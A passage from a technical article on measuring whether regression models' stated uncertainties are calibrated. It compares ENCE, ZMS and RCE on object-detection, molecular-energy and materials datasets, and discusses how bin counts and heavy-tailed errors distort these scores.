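Before recalibration, the plots of RMSE against RMV rose steadily for all four numbers, so larger stated uncertainties went with larger errors. But the curves lay entirely above the diagonal, which means the detector was overconfident. Levi and colleagues then multiplied every stated standard deviation by a constant between 1.1 and 1.2, with a separate constant for each of the four numbers.

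| Box number | ENCE before | ENCE after one factor | ENCE after quantile-based recalibration | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.40 |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.33 |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% | 0.38 |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.26 |

Because the curves lay above the diagonal, the ENCE before recalibration is the average percentage by which errors exceeded their stated size. For vertical position, this excess was 25.4%. Dividing 1.254 by the recalibration factor of 1.2 gives 1.045, an excess of 4.5%, so most of the 4.7% ENCE that remained may mean only that the factor was slightly too small. For horizontal position, the excess was 16.5%, and a factor of at least 1.1 would leave no more than 5.9% if every bin were still overconfident. The ENCE after recalibration was 8.3%, which means that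 some bins were now underconfident and others overconfident, and no single factor can correct both.

Overconfidence of this kind is common. As Laves and colleagues explain, a model learns its variance from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data. The change from everyday scenes to roads may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. The factors fit KITTI, but a detector used on other images might need different ones.

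### Why the weak check led to a good repair

To choose the factor s, Levi and colleagues minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the recalibration data. The NLL is the average of −log of the probability density that each forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. For bell-curve forecasts and T predictions, this means minimizing

T · log(s) + (1/(2s²)) · Σ z²,

where z is the residual divided by the stated standard deviation. Setting the derivative to zero gives s² = (1/T) · Σ z², so the best factor is the square root of the mean squared z-score (ZMS). Laves and colleagues give both formulas. The version that Levi and colleagues print has a minus sign before the sum, and minimizing it literally would push s to zero. The factors they report are sensible, so this is probably just a misprint.

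In the three-bin example, if the stated values within each bin are nearly equal, the mean squared z-scores are 1.69, 1.44 and 1.21. Their average is 1.45, so s is 1.20. The new RMVs are 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8, and the ENCE falls from 20% to 5.6%.

The quantile-based repair did about as well on KITTI, with an average ENCE of 8.4% compared with 6.8% for the single factor. Although it is built on a weak check, it is nearly the same as the single-factor repair when the forecasts are bell curves. The stated probability of an outcome of at most y then depends only on the z-score of y, and the curve R turns that probability into another function of the z-score, which is the same for every prediction. Every recalibrated forecast therefore has the same shape, stretched in proportion to its original σ. Its new standard deviation is σ times the standard deviation of the z-scores on the recalibration data.

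The single factor is the root mean square of the same z-scores, so the two factors are equal if the z-scores average zero. This explains why the coefficient of variation, the relative spread of the error bars, is the same after both repairs. The differences in ENCE presumably come from a nonzero average z-score and from details of the fitting. The quantile-based repair can't help random error bars because it never changes which predictions are more uncertain.

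The quantile-based method adjusts the shape of the forecasts, for example by making the tails heavier, but the ENCE doesn't measure shape. More flexible adjustments can also fit noise. Laves and colleagues compared a single factor with a small neural network that learned the adjustment, on four sets of medical images with tasks such as estimating a child's age from a hand scan. The network tended to overfit the calibration data and had a higher UCE than the single factor.

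Some object detectors still use single scaling factors for their error bars. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), on 3D detection, includes a baseline that fits one factor per box parameter to a quantile-type score. A check on the whole test set is enough for choosing one number, as long as a separate check shows that the error bars are larger where the errors are larger.

### A constant error bar also passes

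A constant standard deviation equal to the overall RMSE gives an ENCE of zero, apart from chance, as for the blood pressure model in the first section. Levi and colleagues use the coefficient of variation to measure how much the stated values vary:

c_v = (standard deviation of the stated σ) / (average of the stated σ).

The coefficient of variation c_v is zero for a constant error bar. In the three-bin example, with σ equal to 1, 2 and 4 in equal numbers, the average is 2.333 and the standard deviation is 1.247, so c_v is 0.53. Multiplying every σ by the same factor doesn't change c_v.

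But a large c_v is not evidence of good error bars. Three sets of error bars for the simulated data of Levi and colleagues illustrate this, if we again assume that the predicted means are exact. The random error bars have been multiplied by the best single scaling factor.

| Stated standard deviation | ENCE, ten bins | c_v | Average stated variance | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true one, x | 0 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
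| Always 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Random | about 50% | 0.47 | 1.37 | 1.33 |

The random error bars have the same c_v as the true ones, because a range from 1 to 10 has the same relative spread as a range from 0.1 to 1. The random error bars are also more dispersed than the detector's learned error bars, whose c_v was at most 0.40. All three sets of error bars would pass the quantile check after quantile-based recalibration.

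The average stated variance, which Kuleshov and colleagues use to measure sharpness, identifies the random error bars but doesn't distinguish the constant ones from the true ones. This limitation is general, because any model that meets the condition of Levi and colleagues must have an average stated variance equal to its mean squared error. The NLL ranks all three correctly, but it also depends on how accurate the predictions are, so it can't show by itself whether a model is calibrated.

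We can also discard the predictions with the largest stated uncertainty and check whether the remaining errors are smaller. Discarding half of the predictions this way lowers the RMSE from 0.61 to 0.35 with the true error bars, but leaves it at 0.61 with the random ones. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Xiong, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, 2024) compares scores including the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), which is based on this idea.

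A low c_v can also be correct, since a constant error bar is right when the noise is the same for every input and the model predicts equally well everywhere. If the typical error varies between inputs, a constant error bar can hide entire groups of inputs with wrong uncertainties, as the section on molecules shows.

Object detection is a practical example of the drawbacks of constant error bars. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to set the width of its intervals so that they contain the outcome at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. In its simplest form, every interval has the same width. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) compared these intervals with ones whose width is proportional to the detector's predicted standard deviation. On three driving datasets, including KITTI, the scaled intervals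 did not lose coverage. They scored up to 19% higher on a measure of box overlap and up to 39% lower on a score that penalizes wide intervals and misses, where lower is better.

Coverage alone would not have shown this advantage. Conformal prediction's guarantee, like the quantile check, averages over all inputs, so even random standard deviations would give intervals with the right coverage. Multiplying all the standard deviations by 1.2 would not change the intervals, because the method would choose a multiplier 1.2 times smaller.

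### What the quantile check catches and the ENCE misses

The ENCE compares only the size of the errors, so it can't detect when a forecast has the right variance but the wrong shape. Xiong and colleagues tested such a case, where the outcome lies on one of two branches, 0.5 + cos(2πx) or 0.5 − cos(2πx), with a little noise. An ensemble of networks that could predict only a single bell curve put the center of its forecast between the branches. If such a forecast has the right variance, the outcome is almost always about one standard deviation from the center, so the RMSE matches the RMV and the ENCE is close to zero.

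The quantile check detects the problem because the outcomes pile up near the 16% and 84% quantiles. In the experiment, the quantile score was 0.0229 for the ensemble and 0.0018 for a model that had learned both branches. The ensemble's AUSE, however, was nearly perfect.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the quantile score is the most stable and interpretable of the four scores they compared, partly because it needed the fewest test examples to stabilize. They acknowledge that it doesn't capture how wrong the predictions can be. All their stated uncertainties came from trained models or from the true distribution, so their experiments never included error bars unrelated to the errors, which is the case where the quantile score fails.

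Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) instead recommend the ENCE in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*. They compared 13 scores on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. For nearly every combination of real dataset and recalibration method, at least one score improved and another got worse, so a researcher could choose a score that makes a method look good. They then distorted the predicted values and standard deviations of perfectly calibrated forecasts by up to 10%. The quantile-type scores wrongly showed an improvement on about half of the datasets, while the ENCE correctly showed worse calibration on nearly all of them.

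Their test favors the ENCE in one respect, because it counts a change only if the score moves by at least 3%. A calibrated model's ENCE is close to zero, so even a small error changes it by a large percentage. Making every standard deviation 10% too small adds about 11 percentage points to the ENCE in a large sample, but only 0.012 to the NLL. This helps explain why the NLL seemed insensitive to errors in the uncertainty alone.

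The two checks measure different things, so it makes sense to use both. Harris and colleagues list the ENCE alongside scores based on interval coverage. Wibbeke and colleagues found that the scores became consistent once there were at least 500 to 1,000 test examples and about 100 per bin. They used 10 bins and saw no substantial change with 7 or 15.

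## Molecular energies: how the number of bins changes the score

The chance value of the ENCE depends on how many bins the analyst chooses. In one study of molecular energies, the researchers called an ENCE of about 5% low without comparing it with a chance value.

### The QM9 test set

QM9 contains 133,885 small organic molecules, each with up to nine atoms other than hydrogen, whose properties chemists have calculated with quantum mechanics. In *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction*, Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on 110,000 of these molecules to predict atomization energy, the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Each network also outputs a variance. The combined prediction is the average of the five predictions, and its variance is the average of the five variances plus the variance of the five predictions.

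The researchers recalibrated the variances on another 10,000 molecules, using isotonic regression to map stated variances to squared errors. This shrank the variances to about 30% of their original size on average. On the test set of the remaining 13,885 molecules, the RMSE was 0.031 electronvolts and the ENCE was 4.84%.

If every error bar were about 5% too small, the ENCE would be about 5%. But a perfectly calibrated model could also score 5% if the test set were small enough or split into enough bins.

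### The chance value for bell-curve errors

For numerical predictions, we can derive the chance value in a few steps.

1. Suppose a bin holds k predictions that all state the same standard deviation u, and the errors follow a bell curve with exactly that standard deviation. Each squared error divided by u² then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.
2. The average of k such values has a variance of 2/k, so the mean squared error typically differs from u² by a fraction √(2/k).
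3. Taking the square root halves a small relative difference. The ratio of RMSE to u therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2k).
4. The ENCE uses the absolute gap. The average absolute value of a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s is s·√(2/π), so the average gap in the bin is about 1/√(πk).
5. With M predictions in N equal-size bins, k is M/N. Every bin has the same average gap, so this is also the average of the whole score:

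chance ENCE ≈ √(N/(πM)).

Quadrupling the number of bins doubles the chance value. In *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (MAD stands for mean absolute deviation), Pernot (2023) found the same growth with √N by simulation. With 5,000 calibrated predictions in 36 bins, the simulated ENCE was about 5%, and the formula gives 4.8%. In *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024), simulations with 2,000 to 16,000 predictions and 10 to 50 bins gave a chance value of 0.56·√(N/M), which matches the derived factor of 1/√π, or 0.564.

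Busk and colleagues don't give the number of bins in their text, but according to Pernot it was 15. With 15 bins and 13,885 predictions, a calibrated model would score 1.9% on average by chance. By the same reasoning, its score would vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.43/√M, or 0.4 percentage points, whatever the number of bins. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone therefore can't explain a score of 4.84%.

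The size of the test set matters as much as the number of bins. Busk and colleagues also used PC9, a more diverse collection of molecules, and reported five scores from test sets of very different sizes. The last column assumes 15 bins throughout.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test molecules | ENCE | Chance value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QM9 | QM9 | 13,885 | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| QM9 (slightly different energy) | QM9 | 13,885 | 7.2% | 1.9% |
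| PC9 | PC9 | 9,234 | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| QM9 | PC9 | 77,615 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| PC9 | QM9 | 112,108 | 3.1% | 0.7% |

They observe that the two models tested on the other collection had the best ENCE despite making the largest errors. Those models also had by far the largest test sets, which may explain part of their advantage. All five scores are well above what chance alone would produce, so the models are miscalibrated.

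### When the number of bins matters

For a badly calibrated model, the number of bins makes little difference. Pernot also simulated models whose stated standard deviations were 5% to 25% too large. When they are 25% too large, the errors are 20% smaller than stated. The ENCE with 5,000 predictions in 36 bins is also about 20%, because noise mostly averages out when the gaps are large, as it does for the ECE. When the miscalibration is smaller, the score is nearly constant while there are only a few wide bins, then grows with √N as the bins get smaller.

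This may be why Wibbeke and colleagues saw no substantial change between 7, 10 and 15 bins. For a calibrated model, going from 7 to 15 bins would raise the average ENCE by almost half.

### Extrapolating to zero bins

Pernot suggests using the √N law to separate chance from real error. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the ENCE for many numbers of equal-size bins, up to the largest number that leaves at least 30 predictions in each.
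2. Plot the scores against √N.
3. Fit a straight line to the part of the plot that looks straight.
4. Check whether the 95% confidence interval for the line's intercept, its value at √N = 0, includes zero. If it doesn't, the model is miscalibrated.

Pernot applied this test to the QM9 predictions and to two materials datasets, Diffusion and Perovskite. The materials predictions came from random forests, which average many decision trees, and their uncertainties had already been recalibrated. The last column shows the slope, 1/√(πM), that the formula predicts for calibrated bell-curve errors.

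| Dataset | Predictions | Intercept | Slope | Bell-curve slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QM9 | 13,885 | 0.019 ± 0.003 | 0.0064 ± 0.0003 | 0.0048 |
| Diffusion | 2,040 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.0125 |
| Perovskite | 3,836 | 0.071 ± 0.006 | 0.0149 ± 0.0008 | 0.0091 |

All three intercepts are significantly above zero. Pernot interprets the QM9 intercept as a remaining calibration error of about 2%, less than half of the published ENCE. That is the difference between an error bar of 0.100 electronvolts and one of 0.102, which is unlikely to matter in practice. The materials models have remaining errors of 6% to 7%. Before recalibration, their ENCEs were about 30% for Diffusion and probably around 25% for Perovskite.

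The fitted line also shows how much the choice of bins can change the published score. For the same QM9 predictions, it gives:

| Bins | QM9, fitted line | Chance value, bell-curve errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 400 | 14.7% | 9.6% |

A researcher who followed the square-root rule for the number of bins would use 118 and report almost 9%.

### Why the slopes are steeper than the formula

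The slope is close to the bell-curve value for Diffusion, but a third higher for QM9 and almost two thirds higher for Perovskite. There are three likely reasons.

First, real errors often have heavier tails than a bell curve, and a few large errors make each bin's RMSE noisier. When Pernot simulated calibrated errors with moderately heavy tails, the factor in front of √(N/M) rose from 0.56 to 0.78. For QM9, the larger factor gives a slope of 0.0066, which agrees with the observed 0.0064. The three datasets rank in the same order by heaviness of tails as by excess slope, with Perovskite highest and Diffusion lowest.

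Second, the derivation assumes that all predictions in a bin have the same uncertainty. If a few have a much larger one, they dominate both the RMV and the RMSE, and the bin behaves as if it held fewer predictions. Pernot kept the uncertainties from a QM9 test set, drew new errors from normal distributions with those uncertainties, and got an average ENCE of 2.6% with 20 bins, compared with 2.1% from the formula. Pernot attributes this dataset's unusually high ENCE from chance alone to isotonic regression, which replaces the uncertainties with stepped values.

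Third, the extra slope can come from real miscalibration that cancels out inside wide bins and shows up in narrower ones. We can't tell from the slope alone which of the three causes is responsible.

### Where the line fails

The line doesn't fit well when there are only a few bins. For QM9, the ENCE with few bins is higher than the line predicts, because several very large errors fall among the predictions with the largest uncertainties. These errors create a large gap in a single bin, which affects the ENCE less as the number of bins grows. Pernot therefore fitted the QM9 line only to points with more than 16 bins. The same cut-off left only six points for Diffusion, and a cut-off of four bins left 13 for Perovskite. These cut-offs are a matter of judgment and can change the intercept.

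The confidence interval is also probably too narrow. Every point on the plot reuses the same predictions, so the points aren't independent, and their scatter around the line doesn't show how far the whole line would move with a new test set.

A calibrated model can have a small positive intercept too. In Pernot's simulation with heavier tails, the intercept was 0.004. This value is too small to explain the 0.019 for QM9, but it would matter for a model with a smaller remaining error.

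The intercept can also understate miscalibration. If the QM9 errors followed a bell curve and were all 5% larger than stated, the ENCE would be about 5.1% with 25 bins, 6.5% with 100 and 10.8% with 400. A straight line through these three points has an intercept of only about 3%, because the ENCE levels off when there are few bins. The intercept is therefore better for detecting miscalibration than for measuring it.

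### Using z-scores instead

Pernot also tested a score based on z-scores, the residuals divided by their own stated standard deviations. In a calibrated model, the z-scores in each bin have a variance of 1. If vᵢ is the variance of the z-scores in bin i, the z-score-variance error (ZVE) is

ZVE = exp( (1/N) · Σ |ln vᵢ| ), summed over the N bins.

A perfect ZVE is 1. Because it uses a logarithm, the ZVE treats variances of 2 and 0.5 as equally bad, while the ENCE penalizes overconfidence more. Two bins with variances of 2 and 0.5 give a ZVE of 2.

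The ZVE also grows with √N. For calibrated, normally distributed errors, it grows about twice as fast as the ENCE, because a variance has twice the relative noise of a standard deviation. The table below shows Pernot's fits. Its last two columns express both intercepts as errors in the standard deviation so they can be compared.

| Dataset | ZVE intercept | ZVE slope | Error from ZVE | Error from ENCE |
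| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QM9 | 1.027 ± 0.004 | 0.0160 ± 0.0005 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Diffusion | 1.11 ± 0.04 | 0.039 ± 0.006 | 5% | 6% |
| Perovskite | 1.11 ± 0.02 | 0.053 ± 0.002 | 5% | 7% |

Both scores show slight miscalibration in all three datasets, and they roughly agree on how much. The ZVE's main advantage is on QM9, where its points follow a straight line all the way down to one bin. A very large error with a very large stated uncertainty has an ordinary z-score, so it doesn't distort its bin.

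The ZVE is based on a variance, so it ignores any bias that a whole bin shares. Pernot later replaced the variance with the mean squared z-score (ZMS), which includes such a bias, and left out the exponential, so that a perfect score is 0. Pernot then repeated the intercept test with this version on nine datasets of predicted physical and chemical properties. All nine failed, although their uncertainties were supposed to be calibrated. Some of these failures may be due to the narrow interval, but the test on QM9 suggests that small calibration errors are common even after recalibration.

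### What makes two scores comparable

Pernot recommends comparing ENCEs only between datasets of the same size with the same binning. To check this, a reader needs the exact formula, the number of test predictions, the number of bins and whether the bins have equal sizes or equal widths. A chance value also helps if the paper gives the error distribution used to compute it. Even with identical binning, comparing ENCEs before and after recalibration can understate the improvement, as with the ECE.

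Recent studies meet some of these conditions. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, predict molecular energies and report 15 equal-size bins and 5,000 test configurations per test set, so their own scores are comparable with each other. But their formula for the ENCE uses variances instead of standard deviations:

(1/N) · Σ |MV − MSE| / MV,

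where MV is the mean stated variance in a bin and MSE the mean squared error. If the MSE is 60% of the MV, this formula gives a gap of 40%, while the formula of Levi and colleagues gives 23%. The chance value doubles too, from 3.1% to 6.2% for bell-curve errors. Tolloso and colleagues don't report a chance value. After recalibration, their scores on molecules similar to the training data were between 15% and 25%, which is above chance but looks much worse than it would on the usual scale.

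*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) estimates blood pressure from optical pulse signals. It computes the ENCE with 15 bins and mentions that the ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. The two test sets have 51,720 and 57,600 signal segments, so the formula gives chance values of 1.0% and 0.9%, and the difference in size hardly matters. But the second test set comes from only 144 patients, with 400 segments each. The errors for one patient are probably related, which would make the true chance value higher than the formula gives. The first set has 40 segments from each of 1,293 patients and should be less affected.

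Wibbeke and colleagues, who recommend the ENCE, write that the number of bins "can be chosen individually". They also use the score to rank models trained on datasets of different sizes, some with fewer than 200 samples. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ENCE of about 13% on 200 test predictions and 1.8% on 10,000, so such a ranking partly reflects the size of the test sets.

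## Materials data: two calibration statistics that disagree

An ENCE is hard to interpret because a calibrated model's score depends on the sample size, the bins and the shape of the error distribution. Two simpler statistics avoid this by checking the whole test set at once, and each has a fixed target value for a calibrated model. But on published data from chemistry and materials science, they often disagree about whether the same predictions are calibrated.

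### One model of errors, two targets

The relative calibration error (RCE) compares the typical stated error of the whole test set with the typical observed error:

RCE = (RMV − RMSE) / RMV.

The relative calibration error (RCE) has a target of 0, and a positive value means that the errors are smaller than the predicted uncertainties imply. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average absolute value of the RCE over bins. The other statistic, the mean squared z-score (ZMS), has a target of 1, and a value above 1 means that the errors are larger than the predicted uncertainties imply.

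Both targets follow from a single assumption about how errors arise:

E = u · ε.

Here E is the residual, u is the stated standard deviation, and ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the value of u. The distribution of ε can have any shape.

- Squaring gives E² = u²ε². Since ε² averages 1, the average of E² equals the average of u². The RMSE therefore equals the RMV, and the RCE is 0.
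- Dividing by u first gives z = E/u = ε. The average of z² is therefore 1, which is the target for the ZMS.

The two statistics weight the predictions differently. Because E² = u²z², the ratio of the mean squared error (MSE) to the mean variance (MV) is

MSE / MV = Σ u²z² / Σ u².

The RCE is 1 minus the square root of a weighted average of the squared z-scores, and the ZMS is their plain average. A prediction with a stated standard deviation of 10 has a hundred times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1 in the RCE, but both have equal weight in the ZMS.

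A miscalibrated model can therefore pass one test and fail the other, as in the two-group example in the first section, where the RCE is 0 and the ZMS is about 4.6. A calibrated model should pass both, apart from chance failures.

### Reading a verdict from a bootstrap interval

A finite test set never hits the target exactly, so we need to know how far the statistic could stray by chance. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, estimates this with the bootstrap, which uses the test set as a stand-in for the population it came from:

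1. Draw as many pairs of error and stated uncertainty as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. Some pairs turn up several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the statistic on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
4. Take a range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Pernot uses a version called BCa, which corrects the range for bias and asymmetry.

The dataset passes if the interval contains the target.

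### Nine datasets, five opposite verdicts

Pernot applied both tests to the nine published datasets that failed the intercept test in the previous section. They include the QM9 energies and the two random-forest datasets. The others come from linear models and Gaussian processes for the same two materials properties, and from neural networks that predict logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between oil and water.

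| Dataset | RCE (95% interval) | ZMS (95% interval) | RCE test | ZMS test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion, random forest | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | 0.96 (0.87 to 1.11) | pass | pass |
| Perovskite, random forest | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) | 0.89 (0.80 to 0.999) | pass | fail |
| Diffusion, linear | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | 1.12 (1.05 to 1.20) | pass | fail |
| Perovskite, linear | 0.055 (−0.003 to 0.12) | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.30) | pass | fail |
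| Diffusion, Gaussian process | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.93) | fail | fail |
| Perovskite, Gaussian process | 0.09 (0.001 to 0.16) | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.15) | fail | pass |
| QM9 | −0.26 (−0.68 to −0.001) | 0.97 (0.94 to 1.01) | fail | pass |
| logP, 10k | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.93 (0.87 to 0.99) | fail | fail |
| logP, 150k | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.03) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.08) | pass | pass |

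The verdicts from the two statistics differ for five of the nine. For three of those five, the interval in the failed test misses its target by only about 0.001.

QM9 is one of the borderline cases, but its two estimates are far apart. The errors are 26% larger than stated according to the RCE and about 1.5% smaller according to the ZMS. The RCE interval is also extremely wide for a test set of 13,885 molecules, ranging from errors 0.1% larger than stated to errors 68% larger. The ZMS interval allows errors at most 0.5% larger.

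The two tests disagree just as often in a larger collection. After Pernot had finished the main study, Jacobs and colleagues published 33 datasets of materials properties, with random-forest predictions and recalibrated uncertainties. Pernot added them and found that the two tests agreed on only 14. The five datasets that failed the ZMS test also failed the RCE test, so in all 19 disagreements the dataset passed ZMS and failed RCE.

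This is partly because Jacobs and colleagues recalibrated by minimizing the NLL, which amounts to pushing the ZMS towards 1. A good ZMS is therefore expected, so these 33 datasets are weaker evidence for the ZMS test than simulations in which the truth is known.

A dataset can also pass the ZMS test only because its bootstrap interval is very wide. In the dataset of elastic properties, five outlying errors raise the ZMS to about 820, but they also widen the interval so much that it still contains 1.

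### A few values decide the average

Both tests depend on averages of squares, and in these datasets the squares have heavy tails, meaning very large values are much more common than for a bell curve. Suppose the predicted standard deviation is 1 for 990 predictions and 30 for the other ten. The ten contribute 9,000 of the 9,990 in Σu², so the RCE depends almost entirely on their errors. Even if every error bar is right and the errors follow a bell curve, MSE/MV typically differs from 1 by about 40%. The ZMS weights all 1,000 predictions equally and typically differs from 1 by 4.5%.

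Heavy tails in the uncertainties therefore mainly distort the RCE, but heavy tails in ε, the error divided by its stated uncertainty, distort both statistics, because one very large z-score can dominate the ZMS too.

The bootstrap makes this worse because it can only reuse values that are in the sample. Suppose a squared error is usually 1 but is 1,000 one time in a thousand, so its true mean is about 2. About 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no large value. Every resample from such a sample averages exactly 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. Real cases are less extreme, but the interval is still too narrow if the sample lacks the rare large values.

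Statisticians have known about this limit for decades. *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (Athreya, 1987) showed that the ordinary bootstrap of an average can fail when the variance is infinite, and *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proved that it needs a finite variance to work dependably. *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Hall, 1990) found that a few extreme sample values can determine the whole bootstrap distribution.

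Here the averages are of squared errors, so the squares need a finite variance. Pernot fitted the errors with Student's t distributions, which look like bell curves with heavier tails. The tails are heavier when the parameter ν is smaller, and the squares have a finite variance only if ν is above 4. The fitted ν is below 4 for the errors in six of the nine datasets and for the z-scores in four. For QM9, it is 2.4 for the errors and 3.95 for the z-scores. These values suggest that the bootstrap may fail, but they don't prove it, because they come from fits and real errors have some upper limit.

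A finite variance doesn't fully solve the problem in small samples. In *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025), BCa intervals for the mean contained the true value just over 90% of the time for samples of 20 with ν = 4.

### Removing the largest uncertainties

To test this explanation, Pernot removed up to 10% of the predictions from each dataset in steps, starting with those with the largest stated uncertainties, and recomputed both statistics. The ZMS stayed within its original 95% interval for all nine datasets, but the RCE left its own interval for QM9 and both linear models.

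For four datasets, including QM9, removing the first 1 to 4% of predictions changed the RCE sharply, so a few outlying uncertainties were responsible. For the linear Perovskite model, the RCE changed gradually, which suggests that the whole tail was responsible. After Pernot removed 5% of the predictions, the two tests agreed much better for QM9 and the two linear models.

The other two disagreements, for the Perovskite random forest and the Perovskite Gaussian process, remained. The z-scores of both models also have heavy tails, and neither test gives a dependable answer for them. Deleting uncertain predictions would be a poor fix anyway, because users need to know whether the largest error bars are right.

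To measure how often a calibrated model fails a calibration test, Pernot generated 1,000 calibrated datasets of 5,000 predictions for each of many tail shapes. A test based on a 95% interval should pass about 95% of them.

| Simulated data | RCE test passes | ZMS test passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell-curve ε, light-tailed uncertainties | about 95% | about 95% |
| Bell-curve ε, heaviest-tailed uncertainties | under 80% | about 95% |
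| Heaviest-tailed ε | about 65% | about 65% |

In the last row, a calibrated model fails about a third of the time instead of one time in twenty. Both tests start to become less reliable when ν for ε falls below 6. The RCE is also biased on heavy-tailed data, averaging above zero even for calibrated models. Using MV and MSE without the square roots removes most of the bias, but the scatter remains large.

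On QM9, heavy tails make the intervals too narrow. A wider ZMS interval would still contain the target of 1, so QM9 would still pass the ZMS test. The RCE interval ends only 0.001 short of its target, so the RCE failure is not good evidence of miscalibration.

### What binning by uncertainty cures

The ENCE is an alternative to these whole-set statistics. If its bins group predictions with similar stated uncertainty, no prediction in a typical bin has a much larger u than the others, so the RMV is stable, though the top bin can be an exception.

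Binning doesn't change the shape of ε's distribution, though, and the errors in each bin still equal u times ε. If ε follows a Student's t distribution with ν = 6, its square has a variance of 5, compared with 2 for a normal distribution, so a bin needs 2.5 times as many predictions for the same precision. If ν is 4 or less, the variance is infinite, and no number of predictions gives the usual guarantee. A binned version of the ZMS has the same weakness. If the bins are based on another feature, such as molecular mass, large and small uncertainties share a bin, and the problem with the RMV returns as well.

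Outliers also distort recalibration. Suppose 999 squared z-scores average 1 and one more prediction has a z-score of 50. The ZMS is then about 3.5, and the best single scaling factor is its square root, 1.87. Scaling by this factor makes every other error bar almost twice as wide as it should be.

### Screening for skewness

Pernot suggests checking the tails before trusting a verdict. The check uses a measure of skewness, the difference between the mean and the median divided by the average distance from the median. It is 0 for symmetric data, 0.64 for the squares of a bell-curve variable, and close to 1 when a few huge values pull the mean far above the median. From the simulations, Pernot derived these limits:

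- Above 0.6 for the squared uncertainties, the RCE is suspect.
- Above 0.8 for the squared errors, the RCE is suspect.
- Above 0.8 for the squared z-scores, the ZMS is suspect.

The scores for QM9 are 0.93, 0.98 and 0.78, so its RCE is unusable and its ZMS is only just acceptable. The z-scores of the two linear models are 0.69, well within the limit, so their ZMS failures are credible. Only the Perovskite random forest and Gaussian process exceed the z-score limit.

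The limits are approximate because they come from particular families of simulated distributions. They also don't fully agree with the fitted shapes. QM9's z-scores pass the screen, yet their fitted ν is below 6, the value where the tests began to fail in simulations. The screen can only identify when a test is unreliable, so a dataset that exceeds a limit is left without a calibration result from that test. Almost half of the 33 materials datasets exceed the limit for the ZMS.

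### Simulating a reference score

The ENCE has no fixed target, but its chance value can be simulated from the stated uncertainties, as in the previous section. Pernot checks whether this value lies inside the bootstrap interval of the real score.

The catch is that we have to choose a shape for ε. With 20 bins, Pernot compared a bell curve with a Student's t distribution with ν = 6:

| Dataset | ENCE (95% interval) | Reference, bell curve | Reference, ν = 6 |
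| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QM9 | 6.6% (4.5 to 8.5%) | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Diffusion, linear | 9.7% (7.4 to 10.1%) | 5.8% | 8.3% |

QM9 fails with either reference. The linear Diffusion model fails if we assume normally distributed errors and passes if we assume heavier tails. Its z-scores are close to normal, so the failure is more believable, but for most datasets the choice of distribution is less clear. The z-scores show the shape of ε's distribution only if the stated uncertainties are right, which is what the test is meant to check.

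Pernot's rule is to try at least two shapes for the distribution of ε and reject any statistic whose reference value changes by more than the simulation noise. The ENCE fails this test when the shape is unknown. The ZMS needs no simulation, because its target is 1 for every shape.

Some researchers go further and treat a bell curve as part of calibration. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses a random forest to predict the energy needed to remove an electron from a material's surface, and evaluates the model's recalibrated error bars partly by how closely the z-scores match a standard bell curve. Jacobs and colleagues used the same criterion, and Pernot objects that very few of their 33 datasets would then count as calibrated. Errors can have heavy tails even when the stated standard deviations are exactly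 right.

### Counting outcomes inside 95% intervals

Harris and colleagues distinguish variance-based scores, such as the RCE and ZMS, from coverage-based scores, which count how many outcomes fall inside stated intervals. Coverage-based scores handle heavy tails better, because an error of 50 standard deviations counts as one miss, the same as an error of 2.

If a model outputs only standard deviations, converting them to intervals normally requires knowing the shape of the error distribution. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, noticed that the shape hardly matters at the 95% level. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction covers between 94.5% and 95.5% of outcomes for any Student's t distribution with more than about 3 degrees of freedom. At the same variance, a heavier-tailed distribution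 has more errors near zero and more very far out, and the two effects nearly cancel at 1.96 standard deviations.

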